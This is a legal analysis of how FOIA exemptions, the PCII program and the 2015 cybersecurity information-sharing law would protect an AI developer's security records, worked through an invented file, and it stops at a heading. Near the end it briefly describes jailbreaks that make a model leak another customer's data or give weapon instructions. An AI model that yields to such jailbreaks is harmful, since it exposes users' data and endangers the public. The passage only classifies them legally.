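Exemption 5 protects memos and letters within or between agencies that the government could keep from an opponent in a lawsuit. Agencies use it most often for records of deliberation, which must predate a decision and form part of the discussion that led to it, as when one official tells another that a proposed verdict is too harsh. The agency must usually release facts in such a record unless they would reveal the discussion. The exemption also covers confidential legal advice, such as a government lawyer's memo on whether the agency may warn the public about a developer.

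An agency can normally withhold a draft of its report as part of its deliberations. In *Fish and Wildlife Service v. Sierra Club* (2021), the Supreme Court protected draft opinions on a proposed regulation because the agency had not treated them as final, even though they turned out to be its last word on that proposal. The finished report is harder to withhold. It may still count as deliberation if it only recommends something to a more senior official who has not yet decided, but it probably doesn't if it states the agency's settled conclusion.

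The developer will often see a draft and send comments, and those comments may fall outside Exemption 5. In *Department of the Interior v. Klamath Water Users* (2001), the Supreme Court refused to treat letters from Native American tribes as internal memos, because the tribes were pressing their own claims to water. A developer that asks for more favorable findings is also acting in its own interest. Courts have been more willing to treat a hired consultant as part of the agency, so a contractor's draft is more likely to be exempt than the developer's comments on it.

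The exemption does not protect a document merely because secrecy would help a program work. The Supreme Court rejected that argument in 1979, in a case about the Federal Reserve's monetary policy. According to the Justice Department's guide, the Court did recognize a limited privilege for commercial information that the government generates while awarding a contract. An agency choosing between AI suppliers could perhaps use this privilege to withhold the security scores it gives them, but an agency that only assesses suppliers could not.

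### Security records after Milner

Until 2011, an agency would probably have tried to withhold a report like (d) under Exemption 2, which covers matters "related solely to the internal personnel rules and practices of an agency". In 1981 the D.C. Circuit extended the exemption to internal records whose release could help people break the law, a reading that lawyers called "High 2" (Society of Environmental Journalists, *US Supreme Court Rejects FOIA High 2 Exemption*, 2011).

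The Supreme Court ended this in *Milner v. Department of the Navy*. Glen Milner had asked the Navy for maps and data on how far apart it must keep stored explosives at a base in Washington State. The data would show neighbors how far the damage from an explosion might reach, but could also be useful to a saboteur. Justice Kagan, writing for the Court, held that Exemption 2 covers only records about employee relations and human resources. The vote was eight to one, according to SCOTUSblog's *Milner v. Department of the Navy*. In *Exemption 2 After the Supreme Court's Ruling in Milner*, the Department of Justice told agencies that the decision had overturned thirty years of precedent, and reviewed the alternatives for sensitive records.

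Kagan had pointed to other ways to withhold such information: classification, other secrecy statutes, Exemption 7 and, if those fell short, an appeal to Congress. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press noted that the Navy could still classify the data even though Milner had already asked for it. Later that year, Congress let the Defense Department withhold certain unclassified information about the security of its own critical infrastructure, but that law doesn't cover a private developer's data center.

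Exemption 7 covers only records "compiled for law enforcement purposes". Among those records, Exemption 7(E) protects techniques and procedures for investigations and prosecutions, along with guidelines whose release could help people get around the law. Exemption 7(F) protects information whose release "could reasonably be expected to endanger the life or physical safety of any ...". Justice Alito wrote separately in *Milner* that the Navy had "a fair argument" under Exemption 7, according to SCOTUSblog's *Opinion recap*. He thought law enforcement includes preventing crime as well as investigating it, and the Navy later relied on his reading.

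The D.C. Circuit followed Alito in 2014, when it let a federal commission use Exemption 7 to withhold emergency plans and flood maps for dams on the Rio Grande because protecting dams from attack is a law enforcement purpose. An assessor could similarly argue that stealing model weights is a crime and that its report helps prevent it. But the commission was responsible for the dams, while an assessor such as CAISI enforces no law and only examines companies that agree to take part, so the argument would be more convincing from the FBI.

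Even if an assessor meets this requirement, neither part of the exemption may cover its findings. Exemption 7(E) suits the assessor's methods better than its findings, because a list of the developer's weaknesses isn't an investigative technique. Under 7(F), the agency would have to connect the report to somebody's physical safety. That connection is less direct than it is for flood maps, which show whom a flood would endanger, because a thief who stole the model's weights would still have to use the model for something dangerous, such as an attack on a hospital's computers.

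### Refusing to confirm or deny

Sometimes an agency will not even say whether it has the records. This is called a Glomar response, after the *Glomar Explorer*, a ship that the CIA used to try to raise a sunken Soviet submarine. The journalist Harriet Phillippi asked for records of the CIA's efforts to keep the story out of the press, and the agency would neither confirm nor deny that it had any. In *Phillippi v. CIA* (1976), the D.C. Circuit allowed an agency to answer this way but required it to justify the refusal publicly in as much detail as possible.

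An agency that refuses to confirm or deny that it has records must show that an exemption covers their existence or nonexistence. If it succeeds, the requester gets no Vaughn index, because an index would reveal whether records exist. The usual way to defeat such a refusal is to show that the government has already officially acknowledged that fact. For classified matters, a newspaper story or a company's statement is generally not enough.

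### The report, the verdict and the assessment itself

If the report is not classified, an official must review it line by line. The agency can withhold passages that describe the diagram or the unpatched flaws under Exemption 4, provided that the developer's original documents qualify. It must release the assessor's reasoning wherever a reader could not use it to reconstruct those details. In 1999 a judge in Washington ruled that the government could not withhold one of its audits under Exemption 4, because the audit was an analysis and "not simply a summary or reformulation" of outside information. That ruling may be of limited help to requesters, since a Boeing employee persuaded the D.C. Circuit that even tables of contents could show competitors how the company gets its planes approved.

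The verdict (e) is the hardest item. The best argument for releasing it is that the developer did not supply it. The assessors created it by comparing what they saw with a standard, just as officials created the loans by approving them. A 2021 ruling also supports release. The judge held that an oil refinery was the source of the fact that it had petitioned for an exemption from fuel rules, but she did not extend that holding to the result of the petition. The FAA could withhold stray sentences from its comments because they were "entirely meaningless" once the secrets around them were removed. A verdict that the weights are not safe from a state attacker would still make sense to the public without the rest of the report.

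The developer's best reply is that the verdict, much like the employers' ratio, is calculated from data the developer supplied. If the assessor used a published scale such as RAND's, a reader could look up what the next level requires and infer that the developer lacks some of it. The developer could add that *Bloomberg* concerned decisions to lend money, while a verdict that triggers no government action is only an opinion about information the developer provided.

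The argument for release is stronger under Exemption 4. A reader can infer from the verdict that a safeguard is missing, but not which one, and under *Bloomberg* that kind of inference is not enough to justify withholding the verdict. The answer could change for a more specific verdict, such as "fails on control of suppliers", because it comes much closer to disclosing what the developer showed the assessor.

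Exemption 1 gives the agency a much better chance. Separating the verdict from the report doesn't help a requester if the verdict itself is classified, and an official could say that foreign states would use it to choose which developer to attack first. Courts usually defer to agencies on such predictions. The requester could answer that Anthropic has already admitted this kind of weakness in its own risk report, so foreign hackers would learn little from a similar official verdict on Anthropic. The Financial Times report on the two developers' security levels would help the requester less, because under Obama's order an unauthorized disclosure does not automatically declassify information.

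A court could find that the fact of the assessment (f) came from the developer because the developer chose to volunteer. A judge in Washington took that view in 2015 of the companies in a Homeland Security pilot program, even where their names appeared only in officials' internal emails. A court could instead treat the assessment as the government's own act because the agency decided to carry it out. In *Bloomberg*, the court took this approach to government loans and ordered the release of the borrowers' names. The agency would also have to show that the fact is commercial in itself, which the D.C. Circuit has required since 2023.

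A requester might do better to ask for the agreement under which the assessment took place. In 2016 a judge in New York held that terms the government had negotiated with its contractors were not "obtained from" them. The agency could black out any secrets the developer had written into the agreement, but releasing the rest would confirm that the agreement existed.

An agency could also refuse to confirm or deny that it has any records of findings about a company. That refusal would be hard to defend under Exemption 4 if the developer has announced the assessment on its blog, because the developer can no longer claim that the assessment's existence is private. Under Exemption 1, the blog post may make no difference, because the government itself has not acknowledged the assessment.

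## How does the Protected Critical Infrastructure Information program work?

The Protected Critical Infrastructure Information (PCII) program gives a developer more assurance than Exemption 4 alone, which only permits an agency to withhold the developer's records. Once the Department of Homeland Security receives a proper submission, the law forbids officials to release it and limits how regulators and courts may use it.

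The program is based on the Critical Infrastructure Information Act of 2002, which Congress passed as part of the law that created the Department of Homeland Security. The White House had proposed only a FOIA exemption for information about infrastructure vulnerabilities. A House committee greatly widened the proposal and included some of the protections industry representatives wanted (Congressional Research Service, 2003). The department published its final rules for the program in the Federal Register (2006). CISA, which now runs the program, reissued them in December 2022 with changes it described in the Federal Register as editorial. One change replaced an "and" with an "or", because the old wording seemed to require companies to claim protection twice for anything they sent electronically.

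### From submission to storage

Suppose the developer in the invented file wants PCII protection for its penetration test (b), which lists three unpatched flaws. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Protected Critical Infrastructure Information* sets out the procedure. The developer marks the document with an express statement that it is submitting the information voluntarily "in expectation of protection from disclosure" under the 2002 Act. It adds a signed statement that identifies the company and certifies that the information is not customarily in the public domain. Spoken information can also qualify. If an engineer describes the flaws to an official in a meeting, the developer must follow up within a reasonable time with a written claim and a record of what the engineer said.

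The developer sends all this to the PCII Program Office at CISA. Protection begins when the office receives the submission, before anyone has judged whether it qualifies. The office has 30 calendar days to acknowledge receipt and give the developer a tracking number. If the developer left out the express statement, the office has 30 days to notify the developer, who then has another 30 to add it. If the developer doesn't, the office can reject the submission or add the statement itself.

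The program manager, a federal employee, next decides whether the submission meets the requirements, a step known as validation. The rules require this only "as soon as practicable", so a document could stay secret for a long time before anyone decides whether it qualifies. The manager can also approve categories of information in advance. A document in one of those categories counts as validated on arrival, with no individual review.

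If the office is inclined to reject the test, it must tell the developer, which has 30 days to respond and can withdraw the test at any point before the final decision. The office also asks the developer whether to keep a rejected test without protection, return it or destroy it. If the developer chooses return or destruction, the office should have no copy for a FOIA requester to obtain. Applying therefore carries little risk, even for a company unsure whether it qualifies.

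Once the manager validates the test, the office marks it with a notice that cites FOIA's third exemption and warns of penalties for unauthorized release. Officials must store it securely, copy it only as their duties require and send it only by secure means. When feasible, CISA runs background checks on the people who will see it, but it can waive the checks in an emergency.

After validation, only the program manager can end the test's protected status, and only if the developer asks for this in writing or the office finds that the information was customarily in the public domain when the developer submitted it. Repairing the three flaws does not end the protection, because PCII status has no expiry date.

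The public-domain rule will rarely help a requester, because the definition of "public domain" excludes information about "system, facility, or operational security". Read literally, that exclusion would cover even a network diagram that the developer had posted on its own website. A court might read it less literally, because the same definition treats information that a company regularly discloses to the public as public-domain.

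### The protections and their limits

The U.S. Code (2024) sets out these protections:

| Protection | What it does | Where it stops |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FOIA | Bars release of the submission and of the submitter's identity | Does not cover copies that an agency obtained some other way |
| State and local records laws | Bars a state or local government that receives the submission from releasing it | Covers only what that government received through the program |
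| Civil lawsuits | Bars plaintiffs and agencies from using the submission directly in a civil case without the submitter's written consent | Requires good faith; plaintiffs can prove the same facts from other evidence |
| Use by regulators | Bars officials from using the submission for purposes other than those of the Act | Regulators can gather their own evidence |
| Privilege and trade secrets | Lets the submitter keep any privilege or trade secret protection it had | Creates no new privilege |
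| Private contacts | Lifts rules against off-the-record contact with an official who is deciding a matter | Does not cover information submitted to obtain a license |
| Leaks | Punishes a federal employee who knowingly discloses the submission with a fine, up to a year in prison or both, and with dismissal | Does not mention contractors |

The FOIA protection avoids the arguments about commercial information and harm that make Exemption 4 unpredictable. The developer's intrusion log (c) benefits most, because the U.S. Code definition of critical infrastructure information expressly includes actual attacks, along with security tests and risk audits, if the target was critical infrastructure or a system that supports it.

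The rules restrict regulators more than the statute does. No agency may use PCII "directly or indirectly" for an unrelated regulatory purpose unless both the program manager and the submitter consent in writing. A regulator that had read the developer's penetration test and later opened an investigation might have to show that the test did not prompt the investigation, so some regulators may prefer not to read such submissions.

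The gap for contractors matters because some assessors are contractors. The rules partly fill this gap by requiring an official to certify that the contractor's work serves the purposes of the Act, and by requiring each contractor employee who handles PCII to sign a nondisclosure agreement. The Act also gives nobody a right to sue to enforce it. A developer whose test leaked would have to hope for a prosecution or sue on another legal basis, such as breach of contract.

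### Criminal cases, Congress and auditors

Officials can use PCII to investigate or prosecute a crime without the developer's consent, even if the developer committed the crime. For example, if a developer had defrauded its investors by lying about its security, prosecutors could use its submission against it. Under the rules, officials can also share PCII with foreign governments for criminal cases, as long as a federal law enforcement official coordinates the disclosure.

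Officials can also give a submission to either house of Congress, to a committee with jurisdiction over the matter, and to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress. The rules also allow disclosure to the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general. An official who shares a submission with Congress, the auditors or criminal investigators must notify the program in writing at the same time.

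The statute doesn't require a congressional committee to keep what it receives secret. If a worrying submission becomes public without the developer's consent, it will therefore most likely be through Congress, though a committee would first have to know there was something to ask for. The government may also issue public warnings based on PCII if it takes steps to protect the source and its business secrets.

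### Voluntary submissions and independent evidence

PCII protection covers only voluntary submissions. Under the U.S. Code, a submission is voluntary if Homeland Security has not exercised legal authority to compel it. Having that authority without using it makes no difference, although it did in an early ruling in *Critical Mass*. Submissions under Executive Order 14409's framework should count as voluntary because developers can decline to take part.

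The definition of "voluntary" excludes information that a company submits to get a license or permit, or during regulatory proceedings. Under the rules, "regulatory proceedings" are only those in which Homeland Security makes the decision. A developer could therefore give a document to another regulator and still submit it to Homeland Security as voluntary. In lawsuits under the securities laws, statements in certain official filings and in documents used to sell securities don't count as voluntary either. An investor could still sue over a misleading statement in such a document, even if the developer had also sent it to the PCII program.

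Two other clauses stop a company from using the program to avoid its obligations elsewhere. Under the first, anyone can still obtain the same information by another lawful route and use it as the law allows. Congress added in 2012 that this includes disclosures the federal whistleblower law protects. Under the second, submitting information to the program doesn't satisfy a duty to report it to a federal agency. If a law required the developer to tell a regulator about an intrusion, sending the log to CISA under the program would not be enough.

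### Can a company bury damaging facts?

One objection to the program is that a company could submit its most damaging records to prevent anyone from using them against it. A California county tried something similar with a map.

In June 2006 the California First Amendment Coalition, an open-government group, asked Santa Clara County for its digital base map under the state's public records law. The map combined property boundaries, streets, tax assessors' data, aerial photographs and buildings. The coalition said the map would help people compare tax assessments and see whether the county was distributing public services fairly. The county refused, and the coalition sued in October. By January 2007 the county was submitting the map to California's homeland security office as critical infrastructure information. It later argued that the federal Department of Homeland Security had validated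 the map as PCII and that federal law therefore prohibited its release.

The county's main security concern was that the map would show terrorists the location of water lines from the Hetch Hetchy reservoir. The coalition's expert replied that it showed only the strips of land above the buried pipes, which people could find from other sources. The county had also sold the map to 18 buyers, three of them private. EFF, a digital rights group that supported the coalition, remarked on the "stiff fee" the county charged.

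Justice McAdams (2009), in *County of Santa Clara v. Superior Court of Santa Clara County*, ruled for the coalition. He knew of no earlier decision on the point, so he relied on the wording of the statute, which bars release under state law only for information "provided to a State or local government". The county had instead provided the map to the federal government. The rules likewise restrict whoever receives PCII. McAdams also noted that if the county's own copy were PCII, federal law would allow the county to use it only for protecting infrastructure and investigating crimes. He concluded that submitting information doesn't change the status of the submitter's own copy.

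After rejecting the PCII argument, the court weighed the public interest under state law and found that it favored release. The county handed over the map in September 2009, according to *Santa Clara County Releases Its Geodata* (2009), more than three years after the first request.

In a footnote, McAdams quoted the legal scholar Nicholas Bagley, who wrote that companies can't use Homeland Security as a "black hole" for information that would otherwise have come out. That holds for the facts themselves. If thieves used stolen weights to attack a hospital, the hospital could still question the developer's engineers about the three flaws, and a regulator could still demand records under its own powers.

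The answer is less convincing for documents. The hospital would want the penetration test itself, and would naturally seek the developer's own copy. McAdams's reasoning suggests that submitting the test to the program would leave that copy unprotected. But under the program's rules, the ban on use in civil cases covers copies the submitter kept and applies to pretrial discovery, when each side demands documents from the other. On that reading, a company could keep a plaintiff from obtaining an existing document by sending it to CISA.

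The rule is hard to reconcile with the clause that preserves other lawful ways of obtaining information, and a court might well refuse to apply it to a document that existed before the submission. The Santa Clara decision doesn't settle this question, because it came from a state court and concerned a public records request. The statute's good-faith requirement may not help the hospital either, because under the rules validation conclusively establishes good faith. The hospital therefore could not argue that the developer had submitted the test only to hide it.

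Validation may not be a very demanding check. The county told the court that Homeland Security had validated its map, but the map included data such as the assessed value of family homes, which the trial judge observed had nothing to do with critical infrastructure.

The public also loses access to information, which Bagley's answer doesn't address. FOIA doesn't cover a private developer's files, so an ordinary requester can seek only the agency's copy. Under Exemption 4, a requester might get the dates and internet addresses from the intrusion log. But if the agency received the log through the program, the requester gets nothing and may not learn which company sent it.

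### Are AI developers critical infrastructure?

A developer can use the program only if its information concerns critical infrastructure or a "protected system". The Code of Federal Regulations' *Definitions* describes critical infrastructure as systems and assets "so vital to the United States" that their incapacity or destruction would have a debilitating effect on security, the national economy, or public health or safety.

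This definition doesn't suit model weights very well. It depends on what would happen if a system stopped working, but a thief who copies the weights leaves the developer's copy running. The main danger is what the thief does with the stolen copy. The definition of critical infrastructure *information* does cover unauthorized access, but only to critical infrastructure or a protected system. A developer would therefore have to argue that the country depends on its model. That argument should get easier as hospitals, banks and government agencies come to rely on AI, and it would be stronger for a model in wide use than for one still in training.

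Working in information technology helps a company's systems count as critical infrastructure, but it probably isn't enough. As McAdams noted, the 2002 law required Homeland Security to plan for the protection of the country's "information technology and telecommunications systems". Congress clearly had computer systems in mind. But a video game company also works in information technology, and few people would call its servers vital to the United States.

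Data centers have a better claim to being critical infrastructure. A successful attack could shut one down, as Gladstone warned, which is the kind of harm the definition describes. The claim is strongest for a center that also runs services for hospitals or the military, and weaker for one that only trains new models, because shutting it down would mostly delay research. A developer that rents computers from a large cloud company could argue that the cloud company's data center is the critical infrastructure.

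The term "protected system" could extend the program further. It covers any system or process that directly or indirectly affects the viability of a critical infrastructure facility. The definition mentions software and stored data, and model weights are stored data. If an electric utility used a model to help run the grid, the developer could argue that the model affects the grid's viability. The argument wouldn't work for weights that are only stored in a data center, since the center would operate just as well without them.

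Information about what a model can do may fit the definition better than information about how the developer guards it. The definition covers potential attacks on critical infrastructure, and the submitter doesn't have to own the infrastructure. If a developer's tests show that its model can break into the software that controls power stations, for example, the developer could submit the results as information about the security of the grid, without having to show that its own systems are vital to the country.

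A developer doesn't have to settle any of this before applying. It certifies in a signed statement only that the information is not customarily public, and the submission is protected while CISA considers the rest. Outsiders can't easily tell whether any AI developer has used the program, because officials must keep submitters' identities secret, though a developer could announce its own submission.

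### When CAISI or the National Security Agency is the assessor

The statute covers only submissions to the Department of Homeland Security. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, and the National Security Agency (NSA) is part of the Defense Department. A developer that sends its penetration test straight to CAISI will normally get no PCII protection, even if it includes the express statement.

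The rules allow a way around this. The program manager can delegate some functions, case by case, to a "designee", who may be an employee of another federal agency. A submission to a designee counts as a submission to the program, so a designee at CAISI or the NSA could receive a developer's documents directly. That would be the simplest arrangement for a joint assessment.

Without a designee, the developer should send the test to CISA first and ask CISA to share it with the assessor. The assessor would then receive it as PCII, subject to all the restrictions. If the developer gives CAISI the test first and sends CISA a copy a month later, CAISI has obtained its own copy outside the program, and the ordinary exemptions would apply to a FOIA request for that copy. The rules also allow indirect submissions, so CAISI could forward the test to CISA, but the status of any copy CAISI kept could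 be disputed.

The developer would also need to give CISA a reason to use the document itself. The statute protects information that a company submits "for use by" Homeland Security, and a requester could object that CISA was only forwarding the document to CAISI. The permitted uses include analysis and any "other informational purpose", so the objection would probably fail if CISA actually took part in the assessment.

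For a developer working with CAISI, the limits on regulatory use may matter as much as the FOIA protection, because the Commerce Department enforces export controls. If CAISI received the developer's records as PCII, it could not share them to help build an export case unless the case was criminal. The NSA routinely works with classified records, so it may have less need for PCII status to keep a document from the public. But classifying the agency's copy would not stop a plaintiff from using the developer's own copy in court, so the developer might still want PCII status for its protection in civil cases.

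Neither route fully covers what the assessors discover for themselves. If the developer's engineer explains a weakness to them, the developer can claim protection for that explanation. But the developer has not submitted anything if the assessors find an unlocked door or break into a server on their own. In the agency's report (d), passages that reproduce the penetration test would therefore keep their PCII status, while the assessors' own observations would need another exemption.

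The one-line verdict (e) is also the agency's own work, but the protection for submitters' identities could still apply. If the developer took part by submitting PCII, naming it in the verdict comes close to revealing who made the submission, as does confirming that the assessment took place (f). The agency could publish the verdict without a name, but so few companies build the most advanced models that readers might guess which one it meant.

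## What does the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protect?

The 2015 Act protects only two kinds of technical information, cyber threat indicators and defensive measures, so it leaves out much of what an assessor sees. It covers attacks on any company's computers, and a company can share information under it with any federal agency, including CAISI. To get PCII protection, by contrast, a developer has to send its information to Homeland Security, or to someone acting for it, and argue that the information concerns critical infrastructure. The 2015 Act has an expiry date and has already lapsed twice.

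### Cyber threat indicators and defensive measures

The U.S. Code defines a cyber threat indicator as information that is "necessary to describe or identify" any of the following, or a combination of them:

- malicious reconnaissance, such as unusual traffic that seems to be probing a system for technical information;
- a method of defeating a security control or exploiting a security vulnerability;
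- a security vulnerability, including unusual activity that suggests one exists;
- a method of getting a legitimate user to help defeat a security control without realizing it;
- malicious command and control, meaning a method of identifying, entering or using a system remotely without permission;
- the actual or potential harm from an incident, including a description of the information that intruders took;
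- any other attribute of a cybersecurity threat, unless another law prohibits its disclosure.

A security vulnerability is any attribute of hardware, software, a process or a procedure that could help someone defeat a security control. It can be a programming error, but a rule that lets visitors into the server room without an escort would also qualify.

A cybersecurity threat is an action on or through an information system that may result in an unauthorized effort to harm the security, availability, confidentiality or integrity of the system or its data. The definition excludes actions the First Amendment protects and actions that only violate a consumer service's terms or license. Because of the second exclusion, if a rival distilled a developer's model by opening ordinary consumer accounts and training on the model's answers in breach of the terms of service, the developer's record of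 those requests might not qualify as information about a cybersecurity threat. The developer would have a better argument if the rival had used stolen accounts or evaded technical blocks.

A defensive measure is an action, device, procedure, signature, technique or other measure that someone applies to an information system or its data to detect, prevent or mitigate a known or suspected threat or vulnerability. A signature is a pattern that security software uses to recognize an attack. The term excludes measures that destroy, disable, substantially harm or give unauthorized access to someone else's system without consent. A developer's plan to break into a thief's servers and delete the stolen weights would therefore not qualify.

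Congress told the Departments of Homeland Security and Justice to help companies identify information that qualifies under the Act and is unlikely to contain irrelevant personal details. In response, the departments issued *Guidance to Assist Non-Federal Entities to Share Cyber Threat Indicators*.

### Removing personal information and choosing a channel

A company can share an indicator or a defensive measure only for a cybersecurity purpose, that is, to protect an information system or its data. Before sharing an indicator, it must check for personal information, either by reviewing the indicator or by using a technical tool. The U.S. Code requires it to remove anything it knows to be personal information about a specific individual, unless that information is directly related to a threat. Suppose an intruder entered the developer's network through an engineer's account. The developer would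 have to remove the engineer's home address but could probably keep the account name, because it shows how the intruder got in. Since the duty covers only what the company knows at the time of sharing, overlooking a name is not necessarily a violation.

Whether a company is protected from lawsuits over sharing information depends on the channel it uses. To be protected when it shares electronically with the government, it normally has to use a system run by Homeland Security, which accepts email, web forms and automated feeds. The U.S. Code makes two exceptions. A company can talk to any agency about an indicator it has already shared, to describe the threat or develop a defense. A regulated company can also communicate with its federal regulator about a threat.

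CAISI does not regulate AI developers, so a developer that emails its intrusion log straight to CAISI may lose its protection from such lawsuits. It is safer to send the log to Homeland Security first and then discuss it with CAISI under the exception for follow-up communications. The clause on channels mentions only electronic sharing, so it is unclear how a court would treat an engineer who describes a flaw in a meeting.

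The protection against FOIA requests covers indicators and defensive measures that a company shares with "the Federal Government" under the Act, whichever channel the company uses. The U.S. Code states that the Act does not require anyone to use Homeland Security's system. The 2015 Act could therefore protect the indicators in a document that a developer gives directly to CAISI, even though PCII status normally would not protect them.

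The main drawback for a developer is that the information spreads widely inside government. Homeland Security's system automatically distributes indicators to the agencies listed in the U.S. Code: the Departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy, Homeland Security, Justice and the Treasury, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. Agencies must also pass on indicators they receive by other routes "as quickly as operationally practicable". This makes sense for an attacker's internet address, which is useless as a warning until defenders have it, but distributing a list of unpatched flaws creates more copies that a foreign intelligence service could steal. A developer may therefore prefer to submit its penetration test through the PCII program, where officials copy a submission only as their duties require.

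### "Withheld, without discretion"

The protection against public release works through FOIA's Exemption 3, which covers records that another statute specifically exempts from disclosure. That statute must leave officials no discretion to release the records, set particular criteria for withholding, or refer to particular types of matter to be withheld. If Congress passed it after the OPEN FOIA Act of 2009, it must also cite Exemption 3. The 2015 Act cites the exemption and requires agencies to withhold indicators and defensive measures "without discretion".

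In an Exemption 3 case, a judge asks whether the statute cited for withholding a record qualifies and whether it covers that record. The 2015 Act's wording makes clear that it qualifies, so a requester has to argue that the record is neither a cyber threat indicator nor a defensive measure, or that the company did not share it under the Act.

As with PCII, the agency avoids Exemption 4's disputes over whether the information is commercial, whether it is customarily kept private, and whether disclosure would cause harm. Repairing the three flaws found in the penetration test would not end the protection.

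The prohibition also binds future officials. In *Argus Leader*, by contrast, later officials could have reversed the government's statement that it would not release the grocers' figures. The prohibition has no exception for the company's consent, although the company can still publish its own copy.

Agencies can still share indicators with other companies, and the U.S. Code requires the government to be able to do so in real time. The Act also requires inspectors general to review whether agencies made indicators public "if appropriate", so Congress evidently expected some public warnings.

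### How the Act compares with the PCII program

The two laws overlap, but they protect against different things. A developer deciding how to submit a document would want to compare them:

| | PCII program | 2015 Act |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Information covered | Security information about critical infrastructure or protected systems | Cyber threat indicators and defensive measures for any information system |
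| FOIA | Bars release of the submission and the submitter's identity | Bars release of the indicator or measure; does not mention identity |
| Evidence in civil suits | Bars direct use without the submitter's consent | No ban |
| Suits over the act of sharing | No protection | Courts must dismiss them promptly if the company followed the Act |
| Criminal cases | Officials can use the submission for any crime | Officials can use it for certain crimes and threats |
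| Leaks by officials | Fine, prison or both, and dismissal | Agencies must have "appropriate sanctions" |
| Expiry | None | December 11, 2026, unless Congress extends it |

The Act's biggest weakness for a developer worried about civil lawsuits is that it does not ban the use of shared information in them. If thieves attacked a hospital using stolen model weights, the hospital could not sue the developer for telling the government about the developer's security flaws, but it could still sue over the flaws.

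Like the PCII statute, the Act lets a company keep any legal privilege it already had. A developer without a privilege might want to claim PCII protection as well, and neither statute obviously prevents this.

Protection from suits over sharing is also limited because the Act leaves existing contracts in force. A developer that rents computers from a cloud company should therefore check whether its contract allows it to disclose details of the cloud company's network. The liability clause also covers companies that monitor their own systems, for instance if an employee sues over the monitoring of office traffic.

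Officials at every level of government are barred from using an indicator to regulate "the lawful activities" of a company or anything it does to comply with mandatory standards, including through enforcement actions. They may use indicators to help write or implement rules on information system security if they already have authority over that subject. Companies must still meet any other duties to report to the government, and a regulator that lawfully obtains the same facts elsewhere can use them.

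The word "lawful" may limit this protection. The Act permits officials to use indicators for a cybersecurity purpose. A regulator could argue that punishing a company for illegally weak security serves that purpose, and that the ban doesn't apply because the company's conduct was unlawful. If a court agreed, a developer would lose much of the protection it had expected. A developer that knew about the LabMD case would probably want this question answered before it shared anything.

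Prosecutors can use PCII in any criminal investigation, but the Act limits their use of indicators. They can use indicators in cases about identity fraud, computer crime, espionage and the theft of trade secrets, which covers most people who might steal a model. They can also use them to deal with specific threats of death, serious injury or serious economic harm, or serious threats to children. Securities fraud is not a listed offense, so prosecutors could use an indicator against a developer that lied to investors only if they connected the offense to one of those threats. If prosecutors charge an intruder, other laws may require them to disclose indicators in the case.

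The Act's exemption from state records laws is also broader than the PCII statute's. In the Santa Clara case, McAdams held that the PCII statute protects only information that a state or local government received, so the county had to release its own map. The 2015 Act exempts cyber threat indicators "shared by or with" a state or local government. A county that reported a flaw in its computers could therefore withhold its own copy of the report. Santa Clara still could not have withheld its map, because property lines are not cyber threat indicators.

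Two more provisions make Exemption 4 easier to use as a fallback. A company can designate an indicator as its own commercial, financial and proprietary information, and the government must then treat it that way. This would help the developer with the intrusion log, since a requester could otherwise argue that a record of a break-in is not commercial. The Act also deems the information voluntarily shared. In 2015 that would have qualified it for the easier test from *Critical Mass*, but this matters less now that the Supreme Court has abandoned the competitive-harm test.

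Finally, the Act lets two or more private companies, including competitors, exchange indicators or help each other respond to a threat without violating antitrust law. An AI developer that was attacked could give other developers the intruder's network addresses and methods. The exemption doesn't cover exchanges of prices, customer lists or future competitive plans, so if the developers also discussed when to release their next models, it would not protect that discussion.

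### The developer's records

Of the items in the invented file, the intrusion log (c) best fits the Act's protection. The attacker's addresses help identify malicious command and control, and the log may also show how the attacker got in. A description of what the attacker took is also covered, even if it was the model weights. Under Exemption 4 alone, an agency might have released the addresses and dates. The 2015 Act would require it to withhold the addresses, and probably the dates too if they help describe the attack.

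But the definition doesn't automatically cover the whole log. Thousands of lines recording ordinary staff activity are not "necessary" to describe the attack. The developer could avoid an argument by sharing only the relevant entries, which would also make personal information easier to remove. If it sends everything, the agency would need Exemption 4 or another exemption to withhold the rest.

The three unpatched flaws in the penetration test (b) are security vulnerabilities, and the testers' account of how they broke in describes a method of exploiting them. The recommended repairs could count as defensive measures. Other passages, such as the price of the test or general praise for the security team, would not qualify. A requester could question the developer's purpose. Sharing the test so that the government could help protect the weights plainly serves a cybersecurity purpose, but the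 developer's argument is weaker if it shared the test only to impress a federal customer.

The network diagram (a) is harder to classify. It shows which machines can reach the weights, and a dangerous connection between two machines is an attribute of the system that could help someone defeat a security control. It also shows firewalls and isolated networks, which prevent attacks and could count as defensive measures. But much of a full network diagram isn't needed to understand a particular weakness or defense. The Act probably protects the parts that show a weakness or defense, and the developer would have to rely on Exemption 4 or the PCII program for the rest.

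### The assessor's findings and model evaluations

The Act would still protect the parts of the agency's report (d) that repeat the developer's indicators. That protection would not extend to the assessors' own discoveries, because the developer never shared them. If the assessors work for a contractor, the agency could try to argue that the contractor is a private company that shared the vulnerabilities with the government. But secrecy would then depend on whether an agency used its own staff or a contractor, and a court might doubt that Congress intended this.

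The one-line verdict (e) doesn't fit because the agency wrote it and because a statement that the weights are not safe from a state attacker doesn't identify any vulnerability. A verdict from the developer's own consultant would solve only the first problem. A more specific finding, such as that suppliers can install software without review, would describe a flaw in a procedure and could qualify if the developer shared it.

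The Act does not protect the fact of the assessment (f), because that fact contains no information about an attack. Unlike the PCII statute, the Act also does not expressly protect the identity of whoever shared an indicator, so an agency would need another exemption to withhold the developer's name.

Whether the Act protects a model evaluation depends on what the evaluation found. If a developer's model discovers a flaw in a company's email software, the report of that flaw is a cyber threat indicator even though the developer doesn't own the software. A score showing that the model solved 60 percent of a set of hacking exercises probably isn't one, because it describes an ability and the Act defines a threat as an action. Protection is more likely for a record of how a hacker used the model in a real attack, though the developer would have to check the record for irrelevant personal information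 about the hacker's victims before sharing it.

The Act may cover information about some jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards, but not others. It defines a security control as something that protects the confidentiality, integrity or availability of an information system or its data. A prompt that makes a model reveal another customer's data defeats such a control. A prompt that makes it give instructions for a weapon may not, because the safeguard protects people outside the system. Tests of whether a model could help make a biological weapon fit the definition even less well, however dangerous the results would be in the wrong hands. An agency that wanted to keep those results secret would have to rely on classification.

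### Two lapses and a series of extensions

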